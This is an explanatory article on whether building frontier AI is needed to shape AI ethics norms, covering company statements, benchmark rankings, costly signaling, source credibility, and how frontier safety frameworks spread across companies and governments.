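# Does influence on AI ethics require a technical lead?

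## What does it mean to say that AI ethics needs a technical lead?

AI ethics is a field, part scholarship and part politics, concerned with how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Its questions range from whether a bank may let a program decide on loans to how much testing a company owes the public before releasing a powerful new model. Since the late 2010s, companies, governments and international bodies have answered with everything from one-page lists of principles to binding law. Some companies, officials and researchers hold that only those who build the most capable AI can credibly shape these rules. Others reply that people can set rules for a technology they do not make through markets, laws, audits, treaties and public pressure.

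In this dispute, a norm is a shared expectation about what developers or users of AI should do, whether or not it is law. Norm-setting power is the ability to get others to adopt, write into law or obey a norm they would not otherwise have followed. This power is hard to observe because it depends on what others would have done without it. A company that announces a testing policy a month before its rivals do has shown norm-setting power only if the rivals would not otherwise have adopted one.

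A speaker is credible to the extent that an audience believes the speaker is both informed and truthful, and an audience may believe one without the other. Legislators may assume that an AI company's engineer knows the company's models well but doubt that the engineer will be candid about a rule that would cost the company money. They may think a campaigner is honest about the same rule but doubt that the campaigner understands the models.

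The technical frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work that produces them. An actor has a technical lead when it is measurably ahead of its rivals at the frontier. A frontier company trains models at or near the frontier, whether or not it has a lead. An outsider is a person, organisation or state that does not build frontier AI, though many outsiders know enough to judge it.

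### The claim as companies, countries and individuals make it

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote under the heading "Technical leadership" in its 2018 Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective in addressing the social impact of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than humans. OpenAI added that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", but gave no argument for this in the Charter. It treated its lead as a means to an end, since it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. In a later post, *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI described one way this lead might help, writing that its "pursuit of leadership in the field can inspire other organizations".

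In the company's more recent *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote as OpenAI's chief executive that key decisions about AI should be reached through democratic processes and "not just made by AI labs". The principles contain no counterpart to the sentence about the cutting edge. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) presented them as a stand against the concentration of power in a few companies. The omission is weak evidence of a change of mind, though, because by 2026 OpenAI had reached the frontier and no longer had to justify trying to get there, as it did in 2018.

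Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a fuller argument in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The argument starts from the premise that science goes slowly without close contact with the thing under study. The paper gives several reasons why small models can't substitute for large ones. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to supervise its own training. Researchers need to see how such methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models can produce compelling evidence of it.

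Most of that concerns research, which bears on rules through the evidence it produces. Anthropic wrote that if safety proved close to impossible, its task would be to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act, but few people believe a warning without proof. The argument also doesn't show that a company needs to lead. Anthropic warned against safety researchers working only with systems "far behind the frontier", and a company in second or third place avoids that problem.

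Anthropic anticipated the objection that outsiders could use the companies' models, and answered in a footnote that ordinary paid access is too shallow, because researchers who want to study a model's internals or retrain it have to develop such systems themselves. How much this excludes outsiders depends partly on policy, since a developer could grant deeper access or a law could require it. It also depends on open-weight models, which anyone can download, inspect and retrain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best of these had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The gap looks large by a harsher measure, the index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models. The company reported in October that the best open-weight models scored 32, against 58 for the leader.

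The claim that a country needs a technical lead to influence AI ethics developed in Brussels. In December 2018 the European Commission's research service suggested that Europe need not win the AI race and should concentrate on values and ethics. Chivot and Castro (2019), who both worked at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called this naive in *The EU's "softball" approach to Artificial Intelligence will lose to China's "hardball"*. They argued that even if shaping AI ethics was Europe's first priority, it would be "severely limited in its ability to do so" unless it led in developing and adopting the technology. Castro told the news site Politico that a more ethical racing driver will still lose in a slower car, and ITIF (2019), a related think tank, repeated the comparison.

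Later in 2019, Castro went further in *Europe will be left behind if it focuses on ethics*, predicting that the future global leaders in AI "will ultimately shape its direction". Most of the article's evidence concerns a different question, whether ethical AI sells. For example, only 19% of Americans in a survey by Castro's own centre would pay more for a smart toaster with an "ethical by design" certificate. The article's more relevant evidence is that 85% of the authors at a leading 2018 conference on fairness and transparency in machine learning, held in Stockholm, were American and 5% were European. By that count, the country with the strongest AI industry also produced most of the research on AI ethics. But producing research is different from setting rules, and the European Union went on to legislate, with results covered in the later European debate.

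Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has made the claim about both countries and individuals. He told a Harvard audience that "soft power is going to be replaced by innovation power" (Harvard Gazette, 2023), where soft power means influence without military force. He was blunter about individuals, saying in a television interview that there was "no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible" (Fortune, 2023). He preferred an agreement among the key companies to early government regulation. His claim about individuals concerns where people can acquire expertise. The leading company is no better qualified by that standard than the company in fourth place, and a retired engineer who no longer builds anything would also qualify.

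### Who is at the frontier in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had the strongest public models at the start of December 2026, and which one led depended on the test. Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the ranking of 17 November, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third, five points behind first place.

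Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 much harder tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, and got a different order. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, and Google's best model fifth with 10.9%. They noted that safety filters had lowered the top two models' scores by blocking some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The order was different again on Arena, a site where ordinary users vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists Arena's ranking for the week to 22 November, with Gemini 4 Carbon first, Meta (another American company) fourth and Fable 5.2 seventh.

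A developer can also lead in one field but not in another. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of its current model, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that it led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 points to 164, but trailed it in software engineering, by 164 to 167. Leads may not last either. Google's best score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 50 to 60 in the three weeks before 17 November, which moved it from well behind the leaders to close behind them.

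The lead between countries is steadier, though its size is in doubt. By Epoch AI's measure, every frontier model from 2023 to about the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models followed four to fourteen months later, with an average of seven. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. Such figures can depend heavily on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests in October, the leader's margin over the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points, compared with 3 on the old version of the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the top score on one of the nine tests.

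If a technical lead in the strict sense gave norm-setting power, then going by these numbers, that power should pass from company to company every few weeks, and different companies should hold it in mathematics and in software. That is hard to believe, so people who make the claim probably mean something more durable, such as membership of the small group at the front or a reputation built up over several years.

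That group needs a boundary, and Anthropic (2026) proposed one in June for a law that would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company can meet those conditions without ever ranking first on any measure.

### Four versions of the claim

The statements by OpenAI, Anthropic, Castro and Schmidt differ in strength, and evidence that defeats one may leave another untouched.

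| Version | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A lead is necessary | Only an actor measurably ahead of its rivals has norm-setting power | A clear case of such power in an actor level with the leader or behind it |
| Being near the front is necessary | Only actors at or close to the frontier have it | A clear case in an outsider |
| Either one helps | Other things equal, an actor closer to the front gets more of the norms it wants | Similar actors at different distances from the front doing equally well |
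| A lead is sufficient | Whoever is ahead has it | A leader that pressed hard for a norm and failed |

A clear case of an outsider establishing a norm in AI ethics would refute both the claim that influence requires a lead and the claim that it requires being near the front, since an actor that is not near the front is not leading either. It would not settle whether a lead helps. A case is clear only if the norm changed what somebody did and was not one that the frontier companies wanted anyway.

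The claim that a lead or nearness to it helps is the most plausible of the four and the hardest to test. Leading companies also have more money, users and lobbyists than most of their critics, and leading countries have large markets and armies. A fair comparison would hold these equal, but there are too few frontier companies and countries to do that well. The effect of a lead is also hard to separate from that of expertise. If well-informed outsiders succeed where ill-informed ones fail, then the influence comes from knowing the systems, and building them is only one way to gain that knowledge.

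The sentence in OpenAI's Charter reads most naturally as a claim that being near the front is necessary, since several companies can share a cutting edge, although the heading above it suggests a lead. Anthropic argued for being near the front for the sake of research. Chivot and Castro called for leadership, but they wrote "severely limited" rather than "unable", so a modest European success would not prove them wrong. Castro later predicted that the leaders will shape AI's direction, which is close to claiming that a lead is sufficient.

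### Four stages of influence

People and organizations can influence a norm at any of four stages: putting an issue on the agenda, writing the norm, getting it adopted, and enforcing it. Each stage requires different skills and resources. For example, a journalist with a good story can put an issue on the agenda but can't enforce a norm, while a regulator may enforce a text it had no part in writing.

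In 2019, Chivot and Castro cited figures that put private AI investment in Europe in 2016 at no more than €3.5 billion, against at least €7 billion in Asia and €13 billion in North America. They also complained that draft ethics guidelines were among the first things the European Commission's expert group on AI produced. By their own account, then, Europe was already writing norms while well behind in AI. Their thesis makes better sense as a prediction about whether such norms will be adopted and enforced outside Europe.

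Governments can also adopt a norm without enforcing it. Castro pointed out that many non-European countries, including the United States, had signed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those principles are not legally binding, so a signature shows that a government accepted the wording but is little evidence that any developer changed its conduct. Frontier companies can likewise propose norms, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but only legislators can turn them into law.

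Each version of the claim must therefore specify a stage, such as setting the agenda or writing the rules, before anyone can test it. A campaign group that gets an issue into the newspapers refutes the view that outsiders cannot set the agenda, but its success does not count against the view that only frontier companies can write workable technical rules.

### The counter-claim

The opposing view also has stronger and weaker versions. The most modest is that an outsider can have norm-setting power at each of the four stages by means that do not depend on building frontier AI. A state can pass a law or close its market, customers can buy elsewhere, an auditor can refuse to certify, and a newspaper can embarrass a company. On this view, outsiders may still understand the technology, and a technical lead may still help, by whatever mechanism. The view would be wrong if the apparent successes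 turned out to be cases where companies had ignored the rules, had already wanted them, or had supplied their substance to an outsider who only signed them.

Some critics go further and hold that a lead adds nothing once money, market size and expertise are equal. The same comparisons that would decide whether a lead helps would decide this. Others regard a lead as a handicap because the leader stands to gain or lose from the rules it recommends. Its audience therefore has reason to doubt its truthfulness, however well informed the leader is, and its influence may amount to regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry steers regulation to serve its own interests. Evidence against this view would be leaders who obtained norms that went against their own interests, from audiences that trusted them more than they trusted outsiders.

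Prominent insiders have endorsed something like the modest form. In December 2024, a year and a half after dismissing outsiders' understanding of the technology, Schmidt told an interviewer that technologists "should not be the only ones making these decisions", as Fortune (2024) reported. His two remarks are compatible because the first was about who understands the technology and the second about who should have authority over it. A government can hold that authority while it borrows, hires or compels the expertise it needs. Altman similarly wrote that no AI company "can ensure a good future alone". Both men were talking about who ought to decide, which leaves open whether outsiders can make a frontier company comply.

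## How could building the best AI give someone a say over its rules?

Building the most capable AI could give a developer power to set norms in at least six ways. The developer knows things about its models that others don't, decides how to build and release them, and can prove that a safeguard works. Rivals may copy its practices, and customers who need its product may accept its conditions. It can also make sacrifices that convince people that it is honest. Some of these ways depend on being in the lead, but others would work as well for a company in third place, or for an outsider with access to the models and the skill to test them.

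### Private knowledge

A developer can test a model for months before anyone else sees it, can study how customers use it, and may run models internally that it never releases. Legislators without this information have to ask for it, and whoever answers them influences what they see as a problem. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described the American government as trying to catch up with the few companies that hold most of the technical expertise. It expected voluntary information sharing to fall short as the companies had more to lose from openness.

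Much of this knowledge doesn't require a lead, since every frontier company can observe its own models. Outsiders can also test a model if somebody gives them access. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an April 2026 test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds no frontier AI. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI had it attempt a 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. This confirmed Anthropic's claim about the model's hacking ability, but AISI couldn't say whether the model could break into a well-defended network, because the simulated one had no active defenders.

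AISI could do this only because it had access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that private auditors also scrutinize companies, using "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify their safety claims. These auditors would need expertise but not models of their own.

A lead matters when a danger first appears in the leader's model. Until a rival builds something comparable, the leader decides whether anyone else hears of the danger. Giving outsiders access to models is a poor remedy, because they can't ask to test a model they don't know exists.

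### Control over building and release

DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page account of Mythos Preview's abilities and risks but did not intend to release the model to the public. Anthropic instead offered it to selected partners so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, a rival developer, among these partners.

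This kind of control lasts only as long as the lead does. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version of Mythos, which AISI tested in May, took over the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic was still ahead a month after its announcement, so its restraint still affected who could use a model this strong. A company in fourth place that withholds its best model changes much less, because users can get something as good from three other companies.

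A lead in the strict sense matters most for control over release, but that control alone gives a company power over events rather than over rules. Anthropic's decision did not oblige any other company to do the same, and it would become a norm only if rivals or legislators adopted it.

Developers also set limits for users when they build a model. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the model's safeguards prevent everyday coders from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biological capabilities. Those limits apply to everyone who uses Fable 5, whether or not they agree with them. Users who object can switch to a rival or an open-weight model, but they give up more if those models are far behind.

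### Proof that a safeguard is feasible

Companies often argue that nobody could comply with a proposed rule. A single working example defeats that argument. In April Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient for Mythos Preview, and Axios noted that the company released a public version less than three months later. A legislator could now ask other developers for comparable safeguards, and they would struggle to argue that nobody can sell such a model with those safeguards in place. But the release doesn't show that the safeguards stop determined attackers, which would take independent testing to establish.

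To prove that a safeguard is feasible, a developer needs a model about as capable as the ones the rule would cover, which any frontier company has. University researchers can demonstrate some safeguards on open-weight models, but critics can still reply that the method would fail on a stronger model or make a commercial product worse. A company in the lead can provide further evidence. If it adopts a safeguard and stays ahead, rivals can't easily argue that the safeguard would make them fall behind. If a runner-up adopts it, people may think the safeguard is holding the company back.

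### Imitation by rivals

A "race to the top" is the idea that a frontier company's responsible practices push rivals to match them. One company adopts a practice, such as publishing its safety tests. Customers, officials and potential employees come to expect it, and companies without it start to look careless. The first company has to be prominent enough for people to compare others with it, but it doesn't need to have the best model.

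Imitation could also depend on a lead. Rivals that don't know exactly why the leader is succeeding may copy many of its habits, including some unrelated to its success. OpenAI suggested something similar when it wrote that its leadership could inspire other organisations. But a rival trying to catch up may instead skip whatever it thinks slows the leader down, so practices that delay development would probably spread less readily than those that don't.

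### Bargaining power over those who need the product

By June 2026 Anthropic planned to expand Project Glasswing to around 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that each new partner had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access, and that Samsung and NATO were reportedly among them. Some partners probably met the requirements already, but Anthropic exercised norm-setting power over any that tightened their security to qualify.

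How much a supplier can demand depends on the customer's next best option. Suppose a bank values the leading model at $10 million a year and the runner-up at $9 million, and both cost the same. The bank will accept conditions from the leader that cost it up to $1 million a year before it switches. This kind of bargaining power therefore requires a wide lead. A company that is ahead by a few points on one index has little of it, unless switching is expensive for its customers for other reasons.

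Governments are harder to bargain with than banks because they can legislate or retaliate as well as buy elsewhere. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made that risk visible.

### Costly signals and speaking against one's own interest

Knowledge gives a developer influence only if people believe what the developer tells them. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, states that a person can't credibly convey private information when others know she has an incentive to bluff. The usual solution is a costly signal, an act that people believe because someone insincere would lose too much by doing it.

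In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when such signals succeed. In his example, employers can't tell good workers from poor ones. A poor worker is worth 1 to the employer and a good worker is worth 2. Getting y units of education costs a poor worker y but a good worker only y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y\* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

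A less productive worker ends up with 2 − y\* if she gets the education and 1 if she doesn't, so she skips it when y\* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y\*/2 if she gets it and 1 if she doesn't, so she gets it when y\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups and confirms employers' belief about education, even though the education has made nobody more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

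A sacrifice, however large, can therefore prove that a company is honest only if it is easier for an honest company to make than for a dishonest one. Spence also pointed out that a signal may be informative about one ability and not about another. A technical lead is hard to get, but easier for people who are good at building AI, so it is a signal of competence. There is no obvious reason why it should also be easier for honest people, and if cutting corners saves time, it may be harder for them.

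CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described four ways in which AI companies and governments can make their signals costly. They can make public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. They can sink costs up front, such as by building test facilities. They can accept later costs, such as continuing verification. They can also pay up front for something that may earn the money back, such as models that are easier to interpret. A public commitment is the cheapest of these, but also the weakest if the company can rewrite it. According to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Anthropic rewrote one of its own commitments.

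Observers disagreed about whether withholding Mythos Preview was a costly signal. The podcast host Rob Wiblin thought it was, and estimated that the model could have pushed Anthropic's annualized revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype* replied that Wiblin gave no source for the figure and had overlooked the possibility that Anthropic was building excitement about an unfinished model before selling shares to the public. If withholding a model raises the share price, an insincere company would do it too, so the act no longer distinguishes sincere companies from insincere ones. AISI's tests show that the model's abilities were real, but not why Anthropic withheld it. The sacrifice also looks smaller in hindsight, because the public release in June limited it to about two months of general sales.

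Only the company with the best model can sacrifice something by withholding it, so a lead makes a larger signal possible. But anyone with something to lose can send a signal by making a sacrifice. A smaller company can pay for an outside audit and publish the results, and an employee can resign and give up shares.

Speakers can also gain trust by arguing against their own interest. Petty, Fleming and colleagues summarised research in which audiences consistently found a speaker more trustworthy, and the message more valid, when the speaker took an unexpected position. A frontier company that asks for regulation appears to argue against its own interest, unless the rules would hurt its smaller competitors more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed that suspicion in October 2025. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports his argument that the company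 supported SB 53, a California transparency law, only after it exempted all but the biggest developers. The burden would then fall on Anthropic and its main rivals.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

Studies of persuasion, such as *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, divide credibility into expertise, or how informed a source is, and trustworthiness, or how truthful it is. A technical lead is evidence of expertise but not of trustworthiness.

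A classic experiment shows how much a source's trustworthiness can affect persuasion. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students articles on four current controversies and varied the name printed at the end. An article on atomic submarines, for example, carried the name of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for some students and that of Pravda, the Soviet newspaper, for others. Across all four topics, opinion moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases when the source was trustworthy and 6.6% when it was not. The students learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source.

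Hovland and Weiss asked the students only about trustworthiness, and Oppenheimer presumably also struck them as the better expert on atomic power, so the experiment doesn't separate expertise from trustworthiness. The gap had also vanished four weeks later, apparently because students no longer connected the argument with its source. An AI company may not be able to count on this fading, because Hovland and Weiss expected the gap to last where people associate a speaker so closely with a position that the topic itself brings the speaker to mind. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of research, also found that highly credible sources are generally more persuasive, though credibility is a liability under some conditions.

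Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, modelled how bias and expertise interact in politics. In their model, an impartial expert reports the truth, an impartial non-expert answers at random, and a fully biased source says whatever suits its side, however much it knows. So the more biased a speaker seems, the less its expertise matters to the audience. This is a serious problem for a company with a technical lead, because being further ahead does nothing to reduce the bias people see in it.

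In their second study, 724 people read about a fictional newspaper's verdicts on two government policies and judged what a character in the story should believe. The second verdict was about 11 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale when it went the opposite way from the first, for example when the paper criticised the government and then praised it. The model had predicted a difference of only 3 points. Being right about the first policy did not make the paper significantly more persuasive, in the statistical sense, about the second. If real audiences behave similarly, a company gains more from an occasional surprising admission than from a record of accurate warnings that all point the same way.

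### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how knowledge and bias combine. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a legislator thinks a new model has a 0.2 chance of posing a serious danger. A frontier company would issue a warning with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. The chance of a real danger and a warning is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the chance of a false alarm is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. After hearing the warning, the legislator should raise the estimated chance of danger to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.60.

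Now suppose the company is campaigning for a law, and the legislator thinks it would warn with probability 0.4 even if there were no danger. The chance of a false alarm rises to 0.32, and a warning raises the legislator's probability that the danger is real to only 0.12 / 0.44 = 0.27. An outsider knows less but has nothing to gain. If the outsider would warn with probability 0.5 when the danger is real and 0.25 when it isn't, a warning from the outsider raises the legislator's probability to 0.33.

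| Speaker (invented numbers) | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with no agenda | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Company with a policy agenda | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Disinterested outsider | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The result depends on the ratio between the two chances of a warning. With these numbers, the company stays more persuasive than the outsider until its chance of a false warning reaches 0.3, so better knowledge can make up for some bias but not a lot. The company's rank among its rivals doesn't affect the result, because a third-placed company that knew its own models equally well would have the same numbers.

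Access could also improve the outsider's numbers. If testing the model brought them to 0.6 and 0.1, the outsider's warning would be as persuasive as one from the company with no agenda. It could also make a warning from the company with an agenda more credible. If that company's warning had brought a legislator to 0.27, hearing the same from the better-informed outsider should raise the figure to 0.69, provided the outsider reached its conclusion independently.

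### Leicht's argument about Anthropic

In *Anthropic Against Itself* (December 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that Anthropic had run into this problem. He assumed that the company had to remain a frontier developer to stay relevant, and wrote that it was also trying to play three roles that were no longer compatible.

As a neutral authority, Anthropic publishes information about what AI is doing in the world. It can also call a "warning shot" by identifying a small harm or near miss as a sign of something worse. As a policy advocate, it supports particular laws, which signals to legislators that industry could accept them. As a political renegade, it keeps more distance from the Trump administration than its competitors do.

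Leicht pointed to three events that happened in quick succession. Anthropic backed SB 53. Its co-founder Jack Clark described a strategy of first winning transparency and then using what it revealed to press for further policies. And the company published a report on hackers who had used its programming tool, Claude Code, for a spying campaign. Leicht thought each decision was made in good faith, but critics saw an agenda. He argued that opponents discount alarming findings from a company that wants a law, whether or not the company exaggerates. The company then has a reason to publish even more alarming findings to compensate.

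The worked example supports the core of this. The company with an agenda knows as much as the company without one, yet it persuades less than the ill-informed outsider does. The example also shows the spiral that Leicht feared. If the company's chance of a false warning rose to 0.6, equal to its chance of a true one, its warnings would carry no information and the legislator's estimate would stay at 0.2. Being a political renegade also makes the company more persuasive to some legislators than to others. A legislator who shares its politics may still put the chance of a false warning at 0.1 and end up with an estimate of 0.60, while an opponent who puts that chance at 0.4 ends up at 0.27.

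Leicht proposed that Anthropic do less advocacy and politics and protect its standing as a source of information. That would probably help less than he hoped, because Anthropic would still be selling AI. According to 404 Media, many of the industry's most vocal critics think that frightening claims about AI serve the companies by making them seem more valuable and powerful. If silence on policy lowered the perceived chance of a false warning from 0.4 to 0.2, belief would reach 0.43, above the outsider's 0.33 but well short of 0.60.

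He also wrote that there was "really no one else who can do this". AISI's tests of Mythos Preview four months later suggest that outsiders can assess a model's dangerous abilities if the developer grants access. His claim holds up better for usage data and for models that companies run only internally.

A company that gave up advocacy would also lose the chance to endorse laws. Legislators expect companies to oppose rules that bind them, so the self-interest that makes a company's warnings less credible can make its support for a law more credible. Leicht doubted that Anthropic's advocacy had achieved much. Its attempt at a compromise on SB 1047, an earlier California bill, had failed, and he suspected that SB 53 would have passed anyway.

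The obvious reply to Leicht is that a company may warn sincerely and still want a law. He conceded that for someone who believes a technology is dangerous, more information about it naturally strengthens the case for regulation. Amodei took the same position in October 2025, promising that Anthropic would be honest and also "stand up for the policies we believe are right". In the example, a company that wants a law only because it has seen evidence of danger is no more likely to raise a false alarm than before, so its warning deserves to be believed with probability 0.60.

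The legislator, however, can't tell whether the company is sincere or strategic. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely, and that a sincere company gives false warnings at a rate of 0.1 and a strategic one at a rate of 0.4. A warning then raises her belief in the danger to 0.38. It also raises her suspicion that the company is strategic from 0.50 to 0.69, because strategic companies issue more warnings. To overcome this suspicion, a sincere company needs independent tests, or sacrifices that a strategic company would not make, because repeating the warning won't help.

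Amodei has since argued that the distrust has causes going back decades and is not only a response to what AI companies have said. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog in August, Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry. If he is right, Anthropic would face much of the discount even if it had never asked for a law.

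## Do other AI companies copy the practices of a leading one?

A frontier company that the public distrusts can still set norms if its rivals copy it. Anthropic has counted on this race to the top since its founding. The best-documented case is the spread of frontier safety frameworks, published policies that tie a company's safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. But the idea came from an outside organisation, and governments were pressing companies to adopt them for much of that time, so imitation may explain only part of the spread.

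### Amodei's account of the race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published two months later, explains more fully that the race to the top means a company sets an example and "market-like forces" push its rivals to follow, not that companies hurry to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Rivals can also use a company's safety methods once it publishes them, though this would work just as well if the methods came from a university.

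Amodei's main example of a market-like force is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. He wrote that other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X once a few candidates have done this. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

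This is plausible, because a company that keeps losing good researchers to a rival will want to know why. But only part of the candidate's message is a credible signal in Spence's sense. Turning down a job is a sacrifice, so it shows that the candidate prefers Anthropic. Giving X as the reason requires none, and the candidate does it at the request of a new employer. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, also worried in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite X to get the job, and that the company they turn down may then overestimate how much X matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still thought the effects were usually good. Amodei did not name a practice that had spread this way, so nobody can check his story against the dates when rivals changed their policies.

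In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argued that frontier companies tend to lead their industry in capabilities, market share and resources, so their practices will probably become a benchmark for everyone else. That may be right, but it leaves open whether smaller companies look to frontier companies because of their better models or because of their size.

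Amodei thinks a lead helps but isn't necessary. He wrote that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can pull others upward "with more force". He added in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

### How frontier safety frameworks spread

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Most frameworks center on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". The developer names a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promises specific safeguards if a model has it.

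| Date | Step | Who acted | Kind of actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Introduced the idea | METR | Outsider |
| September 2023 | Published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Frontier company |
| December 2023 | Published the Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Frontier company |
| May 2024 | Published the Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | Frontier company |
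| May 2024 | Obtained promises from 16 companies at a summit in Seoul | Britain and South Korea | Governments |
| July 2025 | Published a code of practice that asks signatories for a framework | European Commission | Government |
| September 2025 | Enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish one | California | Government |
| December 2025 | Enacted the RAISE Act, which has a similar requirement | New York | Government |

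An outsider therefore had the idea, Anthropic was the first company to try it, and governments turned it into an expectation and later a legal duty. Anthropic did not have a technical lead at the time. In September 2023 the strongest public model was OpenAI's GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude 2 was behind it. If OpenAI was copying Anthropic three months later, it was copying a company with a weaker model.

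Most of the growth came after governments got involved. The first edition of the same comparison, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), noted that only three of the sixteen companies that made commitments in Seoul had already released detailed policies. Four more companies joined the commitments later. By December 2025, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI had published the other nine frameworks.

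Legislators asked for what companies were already writing. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European code asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. The Californian law added a penalty. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a developer that violates its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it is still unclear what counts as one. The companies thus had a good deal of influence on what the rules asked for, but much less on how they are enforced.

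### Why the companies converged

Dubach (2026) notes in *Two Anthropics* that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks share structural features with Anthropic's. The companies may have developed them in parallel under similar regulatory pressure, so the similarities don't prove that either company copied Anthropic.

The dates give this explanation some support. In the autumn of 2023 the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies for its summit at Bletchley Park, so OpenAI was already under some pressure when it released its framework that December. The evidence is stronger for the companies that published later. The Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs that month. Remarks from job candidates are unlikely to explain why three companies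 published within the same few weeks.

But promising governments a framework didn't ensure that a company published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows six signatories that had published no framework by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Cohere, G42 and Naver weren't close to the frontier either, yet they published frameworks, so distance from the frontier probably doesn't explain the missing ones by itself.

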